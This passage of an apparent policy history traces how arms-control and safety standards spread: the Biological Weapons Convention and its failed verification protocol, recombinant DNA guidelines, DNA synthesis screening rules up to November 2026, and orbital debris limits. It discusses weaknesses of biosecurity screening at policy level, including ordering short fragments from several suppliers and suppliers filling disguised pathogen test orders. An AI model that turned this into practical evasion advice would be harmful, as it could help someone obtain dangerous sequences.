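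The clearest American contribution to the text is on toxins. After Nixon renounced them, the American delegate in Geneva suggested wording to add them to the British draft. The British government said in a written answer (Hansard, *Biological Weapons Toxins*) that this wording would "meet the case". The final convention covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", the same scope as the policy Smith had recommended to Kissinger. The convention does not address research, which also suited the American policy of studying offensive methods for defence, although Sims thinks Soviet positions weakened the text as well.

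Renunciation probably mattered more by changing American interests. If the United States had still wanted a biological arsenal, it would have resisted a treaty that required destroying it. Once Nixon had given the weapons up, a treaty required almost nothing more of the country and might restrain others. His government had also decided to live without the weapons whether or not anyone else did, which helps to explain why it accepted a convention without inspections. The American decision therefore made the convention easier to conclude and perhaps also weaker.

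Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 but did not ban chemical weapons until 1993. The difference was that the United States had renounced its biological weapons and kept its chemical ones. Public anger over Vietnam is a plausible rival cause of the 1972 convention, since it put pressure on many governments at once, and reports by the UN Secretary-General in 1969 and the World Health Organization in 1970 drew attention to the danger. But these pressures applied equally to chemical weapons. The main gap in this account is the evidence on Soviet motives, which comes from inferences by American officials.

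### Laws that the convention required

The convention also shaped national laws. Article IV requires each party to take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the banned activities in its territory or anywhere under its control. A treaty binds governments, so a state needs a criminal law to punish a private person who grows anthrax for an attack.

Britain passed its implementing law, the Biological Weapons Act, in February 1974, a year before it ratified the convention. The Act applies Article I to individuals in almost the same words, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. The United States ratified in 1975, but its implementing law, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, did not become law until May 1990. The American act lists implementing the convention as one of its purposes.

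Under the 1989 Act, possessing plague bacteria was a crime only if prosecutors could prove intent to use them as a weapon. When an American named Larry Wayne Harris bought the bacteria by post from a commercial supplier in 1995, prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order instead. Congress made unjustified possession an offence in October 2001, weeks after someone posted letters containing anthrax that eventually killed five people.

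The Security Council extended the duty to legislate to all states in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. The resolution forbids governments to help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit such groups from making or acquiring these weapons, and to control exports and borders. President George W. Bush had proposed a resolution of this kind in September 2003, and the discovery of a Pakistani-led network selling nuclear equipment strengthened the case for it.

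Resolution 1540 binds even states that never joined the convention, because the Council adopted it under the part of the UN Charter that allows it to impose obligations. Some governments objected that a body of fifteen members was legislating for the whole world. In practice, the resolution works slowly. States report to a committee on the laws they have passed, and the committee can offer help but cannot punish a state that does nothing.

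### The Australia Group

Export controls on biological materials spread from country to country without a treaty. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war, and Iraq was found to have bought ingredients from ordinary chemical companies abroad. Several governments began to require licences for such exports, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused by one country could try another. Australia invited these governments to a meeting in Brussels in June 1985 to align their controls.

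The Australia Group, as it became known, added biological agents and equipment to its controls in the early 1990s. It now has 42 member countries and the European Union. The members agree on common lists of controlled items, including dangerous pathogens, toxins and machines such as large fermenters, and each government applies the lists through its own export law. A member that refuses a licence tells the others, who are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. The group's commitments are not legally binding. Unlike the nuclear suppliers, the group does not make exports depend on international inspection, because no biological inspectorate exists.

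National measures came first here, since the group was formed to make existing ones match. The lists have also spread beyond its members. China, a non-member, issued controls in 2002 that closely resembled them. Iran and some developing countries object that a group of mostly rich states restricts the exchange of biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, which Article X of the convention encourages. Members reply that they refuse very few licences, and that Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons.

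### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. Yet it expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed more than 60 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

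The convention gave other governments little help in establishing whether the Soviet Union was violating it. Article V lets parties consult each other, and the United States raised Sverdlovsk with the Soviet Union three times, but it never called the meeting of all parties that the 1980 review conference had made possible. A formal complaint goes to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Sweden and other countries had tried and failed in 1971 to keep the veto out of the fact-finding stage. Proof came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute and fled to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

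Wampler suggests that American secrecy encouraged the Soviet programme, because the CIA's hidden stocks and continued classified research fed suspicion that the United States had never stopped its own. The revelation of the CIA stocks may have reinforced that suspicion, but it came in 1975, when the Soviet expansion was already under way. Nixon's example did not persuade the Soviet government, which mattered most, and the 1972 convention had no means of detecting Soviet violations.

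### The protocol that failed in 2001

Limits on biological weapons are harder to verify than limits on nuclear ones. An inspector can compare a quantity of plutonium with the amount needed for a bomb, but a laboratory can grow a small sample of bacteria into a large quantity within days, using the same equipment that makes vaccines. Sims thinks the parties missed a chance to improve verification in 1991, when the Security Council imposed monitoring on Iraq's laboratories and factories. The American delegation insisted that Iraq was a special case and prevented a Swedish diplomat on the inspection commission from briefing the convention's review conference.

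Three years later, a special conference of the parties agreed on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Dando and Whitby (2025), who took part in the effort as members of civil society, recall this in a study of its lessons. Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who chaired the talks, presented a compromise text in March 2001. It would require states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them, and would let inspectors investigate suspected breaches.

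The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. According to Wampler, the Bush administration doubted that the protocol could verify compliance and feared that it would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg of the Federation of American Scientists had told Congress in June that the protocol protected confidential information better than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had already joined. She added that the protocol's weaknesses resulted largely from earlier American demands. Her second point is strong, because the United States had helped to weaken the inspections it was now rejecting as ineffective.

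Other countries' demands were also obstacles. Russia wanted to set threshold quantities of agents, which other delegations thought would give cheats a legal allowance. Several developing countries wanted to restrict the Australia Group's export controls. Sims had urged the other governments to go ahead without the United States, but they did not. The review conference that December adjourned for nearly a year with "major disagreements", according to an American account published by the Acronym Institute (2002). Later attempts to restart the negotiations, including one in 2011, also failed, according to *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol* (Mathews, 2022).

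### Verification talks up to 2026

The parties returned to the subject in December 2022, when the ninth review conference created a working group to consider measures on compliance, verification and national laws, among other topics. The group began its discussions in 2023. In December 2024 delegates came close to agreeing on two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to promote cooperation, neither of which would have carried out inspections. But the group works by consensus, and the delegates could not all agree.

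In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention and would develop an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. Software could compare scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images to find signs of a hidden programme. But it could analyse only the data that governments and companies supplied or that others collected from outside, and the convention gives nobody a right to enter a laboratory. States would also have to trust whoever built the system. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 before asking others to ban them, but in 2025 it offered no national verification system for others to examine or copy.

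In November 2026 the convention still had no independent inspection body. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) counted 189 parties that month. Recent proposals have been more modest than the 2001 protocol. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes meetings on scientific advice and practical tools. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must cover AI-enabled risks and attacks on people, agriculture and equipment. The next review conference is due by 2027.

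The convention bans weapons and hostile purposes, so an accidental release from a laboratory doing peaceful research would not normally breach it. Even strict enforcement would therefore do little to reduce this danger. Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* concludes that no existing treaty adequately regulates the risks of bioengineering. It proposes a new treaty with an expert body and rules for dangerous laboratories. Governments have so far dealt with laboratory safety mainly through national rules and guidelines.

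## Genetic engineering and DNA synthesis: national safety guidelines and their spread

The first safety rules for genetic engineering came from biologists who worried about their own experiments. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University joined DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Biologists call DNA joined from different organisms recombinant DNA. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but held back after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. A year later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy foreign DNA inserted into them.

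### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write safety guidelines. About 140 people, many of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that precautions should match the estimated risk of each experiment and that a few kinds of experiment should wait. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

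NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was ordinary good practice at an open laboratory bench.
- P2 added limits on who could enter and equipment to trap fine droplets.
- P3 required air to flow into the room and work to take place in ventilated safety cabinets.
- P4 required a separate area with airlocks, showers and treatment of all waste.

Scientists also had to use bacteria that would survive poorly outside the laboratory, a precaution known as biological containment. The lowest grade was K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the gut. For the middle grade, researchers had to weaken the strain until no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. The highest grade required tests in animals and people to confirm this. Scientists could to some extent trade one kind of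 precaution for the other. An experiment with random fragments of primate DNA, for instance, needed either P4 with the middle grade or P3 with the highest.

NIH imposed the guidelines as a condition of its grants, without a statute. Each institution had to set up a committee to review its experiments, and a scientist who ignored the rules could lose funding. In 1978 NIH extended them to every recombinant DNA experiment at any institution that received NIH money for such work, including experiments funded by others. Companies without federal grants could ignore them, though many chose to comply. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have bound everyone, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city that year.

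### How other countries used them

In Britain, one official committee reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and a second proposed a code in August 1976, two months after NIH issued its guidelines. Like the NIH guidelines, the British code had four levels of physical containment, but it relied less on weakened bacteria. In 1978 the government used workplace safety law to require laboratories to notify it of their experiments, so the British rules covered companies as well.

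Canada's Medical Research Council issued guidelines in 1977, followed by West Germany in 1978 and Japan in 1979. All three combined physical and biological containment, as NIH had done. The clearest sign of copying is that Japanese regulations still use the labels P1, P2 and P3, which NIH later dropped. The American rules also spread through funding, because a foreign scientist with an NIH grant had to follow the host country's rules or, if it had none, the American ones.

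Governments also copied each other when they relaxed the rules. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 could not easily become an epidemic pathogen, and NIH began lowering its requirements the next year. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only the lowest level of containment. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994), a history of American and British policy, gives more weight to competition than to the safety evidence. In Wright's account, each government feared that stricter rules would drive research and investment to the other. The two explanations are hard to separate because the safety evidence and the first biotechnology companies arrived in the same few years. The spread of looser rules is the reverse of Vogel's California effect, in which the stricter standard spreads.

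In July 1986 the OECD's governing council adopted a non-binding recommendation on the use of recombinant organisms in industry, agriculture and the environment. National officials had been preparing it since 1983, starting from their countries' existing guidelines. Those guidelines matched laboratory containment to risk, and the officials extended this principle to factories, adding a basic containment level for organisms with a long record of safe industrial use. They also advised testing organisms outdoors case by case and in stages, from the greenhouse to small plots to open fields.

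The officials found no scientific basis for laws aimed specifically at recombinant organisms. This suited the United States, which had announced a month earlier that it would regulate biotechnology under existing statutes. The European Community instead adopted two directives specifically for modified organisms in 1990. NIH borrowed from the OECD in 1991, when it added a similar basic level for large-scale work.

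The NIH guidelines came before the other detailed national rules and the OECD text, and the shared pairing of precautions and Japan's use of the American labels suggest borrowing. The main rival explanation is the Asilomar conference. Foreign scientists, including the British biologist Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, helped write its conclusions and could have written similar rules at home without copying an American text. That probably explains Britain's rules, but it does not explain why Japan used the American labels. The American guidelines served as a template for some countries and as a precedent for the OECD.

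### The Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a binding treaty on genetically modified organisms, grew out of a dispute about trade. Companies began to sell modified seed in the 1990s. Many developing countries had no biosafety laws and feared that exporters would use their fields as test sites. At their urging, the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity required its parties to consider a biosafety protocol.

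The talks broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 because six exporting countries, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, would not accept rules that might hold up bulk shipments of maize and soya. Negotiators reached a compromise in Montreal in January 2000, and the Protocol entered into force in September 2003. An exporter must notify the importing country and get its consent before the first shipment of seed or any other living modified organism meant for release into the environment. Governments may refuse even if the science is uncertain. The rules are lighter for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing. Countries post their approvals on a shared website, and shipping papers state that a cargo may contain modified organisms.

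The Cartagena Protocol exempts organisms bound for contained laboratories from its consent procedure, so it leaves most of what the NIH guidelines cover to national law. The procedure also does not cover an engineered virus that stays in the country where it was made. The European Community's 1990 directive, which required official consent before anyone released a modified organism, is a closer precedent for the Protocol than any American rule. The United States could not join because it has never ratified the parent Convention on Biological Diversity, though its delegates bargained hard on the exporters' side.

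### Checking the customer and the sequence

The Asilomar scientists were concerned with accidents. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook, New York, drew attention to misuse when they made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and DNA bought from commercial suppliers. Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that make it to specification, so these companies are well placed to detect attempts at misuse.

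A DNA supplier checks whether the customer and their institution exist, whether they appear on a list of sanctioned buyers, and whether anything about the order looks odd. Software also compares the DNA's sequence of chemical letters with databases of known organisms. If the sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen or a toxin gene, an employee examines the match and asks what the customer wants the DNA for. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or report it.

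Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to a few firms in the early 2000s that acted partly to prevent bad regulation. In 2004 Congress made it a serious crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus so loosely that the law arguably covered the harmless virus in the vaccine. Suppliers worried that they could break the law by filling an ordinary order. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, which showed how little some companies checked their orders.

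A group formed by five German firms published a screening code on 3 November 2009. On 19 November five other companies, including the largest suppliers, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and announced its own code, the Harmonized Screening Protocol. Two of the consortium's founders had earlier proposed a cheaper method that relied on software alone, but withdrew it when critics objected that it would miss too much. Both codes therefore required a human expert to review suspicious matches. Expert time is expensive, and its share of costs has grown as DNA has become cheaper.

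### The American texts

The US government published its draft guidance eight days after the consortium's announcement. As the companies knew, officials had been working on it since 2007, after an advisory board recommended common screening standards. HHS, the US health department, received 22 responses to the draft and issued the final guidance in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes it as the first screening guidance from any national government. The guidance was voluntary and asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to detect any stretch of 200 base pairs that matched a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else.

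The consortium revised its protocol in 2017 to help members follow the guidance, and limited sales of regulated sequences to "bona fide" researchers. The health department adopted this term when it rewrote the guidance in October 2023. The new version covered RNA as well as DNA, shortened the stretch that suppliers should check to 50 letters, and applied to makers of benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. It also introduced a wider category, "sequences of concern", which includes sequences from unregulated organisms if they contribute to disease or toxicity.

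The October 2023 guidance was still voluntary, but that month President Joe Biden signed an order on artificial intelligence that directed officials to make screening a condition of research grants. The resulting *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published in 2024, would require scientists with federal life-science funding to buy DNA, RNA and synthesisers only from suppliers that declared they followed its rules. The advisory board had suggested using grants this way in 2006, and NIH had done so with recombinant DNA in 1976.

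The condition was due to apply from 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework by August, and to produce a plan by November for extending screening to research without federal funding. They missed both deadlines. Epstein and colleagues found that some academic researchers did not know which rules applied, or whether the 2023 guidance was still in effect.

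The British government published its own guidance, also voluntary, on 8 October 2024. It treats customers, sequences and machines similarly to the American texts, but it relies on British lists of regulated organisms and recommends that suppliers update customers' details every 18 months. The same year, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published ISO 20688-2, a quality standard for synthetic genes. Part of it covers the screening of customers and of sequences of 50 base pairs or more. The standard applies only to double-stranded DNA and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

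| Text | Legal force | What suppliers check |
|---|---|---|
| Industry protocol, 2009 | Voluntary for member companies | Customers and all gene orders |
| US guidance, 2010 | Voluntary | Customers; double-stranded DNA, in stretches of 200 base pairs |
| US guidance, 2023 | Voluntary | Customers; DNA and RNA of 50 letters or more; buyers of synthesisers |
| US framework, 2024 | Condition of federal research grants, under revision from May 2025 | Much the same as the 2023 guidance |
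| ISO 20688-2, 2024 | Voluntary | Customers; double-stranded DNA of 50 base pairs or more |
| British guidance, 2024 | Voluntary | Customers; DNA and RNA orders; buyers of synthesisers |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed 2025 | Would bind all sellers in the EU | Customers; sequences of concern; buyers of synthesisers |
| US policy, November 2026 | Condition of federal research grants, in full force from October 2027 | Customers; DNA and RNA of 50 letters or more; jobs on new synthesisers |

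### The position in late 2026

The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it differs from the 2024 framework. Suppliers can no longer simply declare that they comply. They must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will test both the software and the suppliers. New benchtop DNA synthesisers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

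*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an account for Chinese readers, reports comments on the policy by Kevin Esvelt of MIT and other specialists. Esvelt, a prominent advocate of screening, welcomed the policy but thinks a buyer could still evade it by ordering very short pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy leaves older synthesisers in use, and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding.

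Laboratories and companies without federal money are not covered. Two bills would close that gap. The Senate bill, S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January with Senator Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). If this Congress does not pass the bills before it ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

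FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reported in June that American manufacturers of synthetic DNA had joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in an open letter calling for mandatory screening. The manufacturers' position fits DeSombre's account of regulated industries, since companies that already pay for screening have to compete with companies that skip it. Larger firms can also bear the cost of compliance more easily, so a law might give them a less defensible advantage over smaller competitors.

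The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) would go further than any American rule so far. The Commission proposed it on 16 December 2025 as a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Everyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU would have to screen, with penalties of up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Ministers agreed on a companion directive in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), but the screening rules are in the regulation, which was still under discussion when a committee of the Austrian parliament debated it on 7 October. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) records general support for its aims and a warning from Austria's regional governments against moving more powers to the Commission. Observers expect the EU to adopt the regulation in 2027.

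### Whose text is the model

The industry codes appeared only weeks before the first American guidance, and each side knew what the other was drafting. The United States first issued guidance fourteen years before any other government did. Its 2023 guidance is the strongest candidate for the current model, because the British guidance and the ISO standard followed it and share its main features. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compared the ISO standard, the British guidance, the industry protocol and the American framework, and found that all four call for screening every order, with closer scrutiny of those containing sequences of concern; verifying every customer's identity; checking that buyers of such sequences are legitimate; checking the intended use; and taking account of resale.

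There is some evidence of how the text spread. NIST led the American delegation to the ISO working group, and Epstein and colleagues credit the standard with putting the American definition of concern into an international document. However, ISO standards usually take several years to draft, so the group had probably begun before the 2023 guidance was final. To explain the spread to Britain, Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, point to informal contacts among officials and Britain's habit of following American technology policy. They do not cite drafting records, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

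The main alternative explanation for the similarity between national rules is the industry's influence. The same consortium has members in several countries, and it updated its protocol in September 2024 to match the American framework. Governments that consulted the same companies about the same software would have written similar rules even without the American example. The technical content is best seen as a joint product of American officials and the industry. Other countries still have no binding national screening law to copy, because the American rules are conditions on grants and the bills have not passed. If the EU adopts its regulation first, countries that want a statute will have a European one to follow, though much of its content was first worked out in the United States.

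### Orders from abroad

A funding condition spreads differently from an ordinary national law because it binds the buyer. A scientist with a federal grant must use a certified supplier even when ordering from abroad. Foreign companies that want these customers therefore have a reason to meet the American standard. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and argue that rules on access to this market could promote screening worldwide without a treaty. They suggest that American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders.

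This resembles the Brussels effect, but a supplier may be able to run separate versions cheaply by screening orders from federally funded customers and filling the rest unchecked. Many suppliers will probably screen everyone for convenience, but the November 2026 policy does not require it. There is also little experience to judge from, since the 2024 condition was due to start only nine days before Trump ordered its revision.

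The share of the market that screens orders is a poor measure of safety, because someone planning an attack would look for a supplier that does not screen. Screening half of all orders could therefore reduce the danger by much less than half. A statute covering every sale in the United States would still not reach a foreign company selling to a foreign customer, and a pathogen made from that order could spread to the United States. The same applies to the EU. Mehta and Hopkins note that China and India have no national screening policy. A New Zealand bill would require screening, but it has stalled over unrelated provisions on modified organisms.

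Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the industry consortium and say they screen their orders. This helps, but the consortium can set terms only for companies that choose to join. In 2024 Esvelt and two colleagues reported that 36 of 38 suppliers, 12 of them consortium members, had filled disguised test orders related to the 1918 influenza virus. The consortium replied that the suppliers knew the orders came from respected MIT laboratories and had screened them correctly. Even if so, the outcome depended on each company's judgement of its customer, and a supplier in a country without screening rules does not have to make that judgement.

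## Space debris, anti-satellite tests and asteroid searches: the spread of national standards

Space agencies spread their safety rules much as health officials and DNA suppliers did, through technical guidelines that specialists wrote and no parliament ratified. In 1995 NASA set a 25-year limit on how long a dead satellite should stay in low orbit. Agencies and regulators in other countries later used the same limit, so its spread is fairly easy to trace.

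### How debris multiplies

Satellites in low Earth orbit, up to 2,000 kilometres above the ground, travel at roughly 7 kilometres a second, so a fragment the size of a marble can wreck one. Air resistance brings down objects at an altitude of 400 kilometres within a few years, but objects at 900 kilometres take a century or more to fall. In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais argued that as satellites accumulated they would start to collide, and that the fragments would hit other satellites and make more fragments. Kessler recalled in an interview with Aerospace America that they published the paper without management's permission. An official at their NASA centre then advised taking the idea to every other country active in space.

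NASA (2025) describes a 2006 simulation in which all launches stop, but after about 2055 collisions still create objects faster than air resistance removes them. The first collision between two intact satellites, one American and one Russian, happened in 2009 and left about 2,000 fragments large enough to track.

Debris would kill few people directly, but it is a global danger because it could destroy satellites that provide weather forecasts, navigation and warning of missile attacks, and because fragments from one country's satellites can hit those of any other country.

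### Why NASA chose 25 years

Engineers dealt with explosions first. Spent rocket stages often blew up in orbit because they still contained fuel, so in the early 1980s operators began to empty the tanks after use. The National Research Council's *Mitigation of Orbital Debris* (2011) credits this with cutting the growth in tracked explosion fragments from 150 a year to 50. The practice cost little, and operators adopted it before anyone had written a requirement.

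Collisions were a harder problem, because a satellite with empty tanks can still be hit. By the early 1990s NASA's modellers had concluded that operators would have to remove dead satellites and rocket stages from crowded orbits. An operator can use the last of a satellite's fuel to move it lower, where air resistance will bring it down. A shorter deadline for removal requires a lower orbit and more fuel, which shortens the satellite's working life. The models showed little long-term difference between removing an object at once and removing it after 25 years, so NASA chose 25 years as a compromise.

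NASA's *Guidelines and Assessments for Limiting Orbital Debris* (1995) set out how its project managers should assess their missions. It was the first comprehensive set of debris guidelines from any space agency, according to NASA's *Debris Mitigation*. The US government used these guidelines to draft standard practices for all its agencies in 1997, and adopted the practices in 2001. Neither text was a statute, and neither bound private companies.

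### From NASA to the space agencies' committee

A European Ariane rocket stage exploded in November 1986, leaving 492 large pieces of debris and prompting the international work. NASA held a conference on such explosions the next May, and in October 1987 it began regular meetings with the European Space Agency (ESA). A 1989 American government report recommended talks with other countries to coordinate debris policies, and by the end of that year NASA had also set up working groups with the Soviet Union and Japan.

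Johnson's *Origin of the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee* traces the committee (IADC) to these meetings. NASA's specialists were tired of running three nearly identical sets of talks, and the four partners merged them in 1993. The Chinese, French, Indian and British agencies had joined by 1996.

The committee adopted its guidelines by consensus in October 2002. IADC (2002) wrote that its own study, other studies and "a number of existing national guidelines" had found 25 years to be a reasonable limit on orbital lifetime. Its sources include NASA's 1995 standard, the American government practices, and Japanese, French, Russian and European standards issued between 1996 and 2000.

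| Text | Legal force | How long a dead satellite may stay in low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| NASA safety standard, 1995 | Guidelines for NASA's own projects | 25 years |
| US government practices, 2001 | Guidelines for American agencies | 25 years |
| IADC guidelines, 2002 | Non-binding | 25 years |
| COPUOS guidelines, 2007 | Non-binding | No number |
| French technical regulation, 2011 | Binds operators under French law | 25 years |
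| FCC rule, 2022 | Binds satellites that the FCC licenses or admits to the US market | 5 years |
| ESA requirements, 2023 | Bind ESA's own missions | 5 years |
| IADC guidelines, revised 2025 | Non-binding | As short as practicable, at most 25 years |

The 25-year limit in the international text probably came from the American standard, which was published first, though the reasoning behind it was common to all the agencies. Engineers elsewhere might have reached a similar figure on their own, since every agency faces the same trade-off between fuel and risk. Before accepting the rule, ESA tested limits from zero to 100 years and found that 25 was the shortest that didn't require a disproportionate amount of fuel. But NASA had already published that limit, and ESA's calculation could hardly have singled out 25 over, say, 20 or 30.

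Another American limit took longer to spread. NASA and the US government had limited the expected casualties from a falling satellite to 1 in 10,000 per re-entry, and Japan's space agency used the same figure. The committee set no such limit in 2002, as Yakovlev's *The "IADC Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines" and Supporting Documents* noted in 2005, but it now recommends 1 in 10,000.

### Where the United Nations dropped the number

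The IADC presented its guidelines in February 2003 to the technical subcommittee of COPUOS, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. COPUOS makes every decision by consensus. Governments sent comments in 2004, and the subcommittee decided to write its own document.

Yakovlev, who spoke for the IADC's working group on mitigation, describes one objection to a fixed 25-year deadline. The deadline contradicted principles on nuclear power in space that the UN had already adopted. These allow operators to park a used reactor in a high orbit until its radioactivity has decayed, which takes far longer than 25 years.

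The sixth guideline in COPUOS's *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines* recommends that operators bring satellites down in a controlled way or, if they cannot, leave them in orbits that "avoid their long-term presence" in the low Earth region. COPUOS explained that it wanted "high-level qualitative guidelines" with wider acceptance than the IADC text, to which it referred readers for detail. The subcommittee adopted the guidelines in February 2007, COPUOS accepted them in June, and the General Assembly endorsed them in December. They were still modelled on the American standard, by way of the IADC text, but left out its numerical limit on how long satellites could stay in low orbit.

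### Licences and the move to five years

National regulators restored the 25-year limit when they wrote binding rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites because they use radio frequencies, has required debris plans from applicants since 2004, using 25 years as the benchmark. France passed a Space Operations Act in 2008 and applied the limit in a 2011 technical regulation. Most spacefaring countries have put some version of the UN and IADC guidelines into their licensing rules, according to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*. These laws mostly followed the international texts rather than shaping them.

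J.-C. Liou, the head of NASA's debris office, put global compliance with the rule at "far less than 50 percent" in SatNews' *Most Satellite Operators Fail to Follow Space Debris Rules* (2020). NASA has missed the target too. It shut down its EO-1 satellite in 2017 and expects it to stay in orbit until 2056, because the sun was less active than the designers had assumed, which made the upper atmosphere thinner, reducing drag. In a NASA simulation completed in 2012, the number of objects in low orbit grew by more than half over 200 years even when 95 percent of operators obeyed the rule.

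In September 2022 the FCC cut the limit to five years, saying it was "no longer sustainable" to leave satellites in orbit for decades. The rule covers satellites launched from late September 2024. According to SpaceNews, it also applies to foreign-licensed satellites whose owners want to serve the American market, so it could spread through market access as Vogel and Bradford describe. In 2023 ESA also cut the limit for its own missions from 25 years to five.

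NASA had opposed the change. When the government updated its practices in 2019, the Defense Department and several other agencies argued with NASA over the disposal rule, and the new version kept the 25-year limit. Liou told SatNews that a five-year rule would bring no very significant benefit. The Space Review's *Weighing overall societal benefit* says that a strict deadline could force small research satellites to carry engines their operators cannot afford. However, the 2012 simulation assumed that launches would continue at the rate of 2004 to 2011. Companies have since launched thousands of satellites, so the simulation is weak evidence about the right limit today.

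The United States therefore has one limit for its government's satellites and a stricter one for commercial operators. In July 2026 the FCC adopted a broad rewrite of its licensing rules, *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026). Officials had said beforehand that the existing debris rules would stay, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Set to Consider Rewrite of Satellite Licensing Rules* (2026). IADC (2025) kept the 25-year maximum instead of adopting the stricter limit, though it noted that many operators of large constellations already limit themselves to weeks or months.

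### The pledge against anti-satellite missile tests

Missile tests against satellites create debris deliberately. In January 2007, a month before the COPUOS subcommittee adopted its guidelines, China destroyed one of its old weather satellites at an altitude of about 850 kilometres, creating more than 3,000 trackable fragments, the largest cloud on record. The Chinese space agency had accepted the IADC guidelines, which say operators should avoid such destruction. The COPUOS version is similar but allows "necessary" break-ups at low altitude, where fragments soon fall out of orbit. India destroyed a satellite at under 300 kilometres in 2019. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one at nearly 500 kilometres, forcing the crew of the International Space Station, including Russians, to shelter in their capsules.

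On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth's surface straight to their target. A later president could reverse this formal government decision. It leaves the United States free to own such missiles, use them in a war and test them without hitting anything. Unlike the 1992 law on nuclear testing, it does not lapse if another country conducts a test.

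The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had already destroyed its own satellites with missiles in 1985 and 2008, and its missile-defence interceptors can reach low orbits. Russia and China made this point when they objected to the pledge. Nixon had been in a similar position when he renounced biological weapons.

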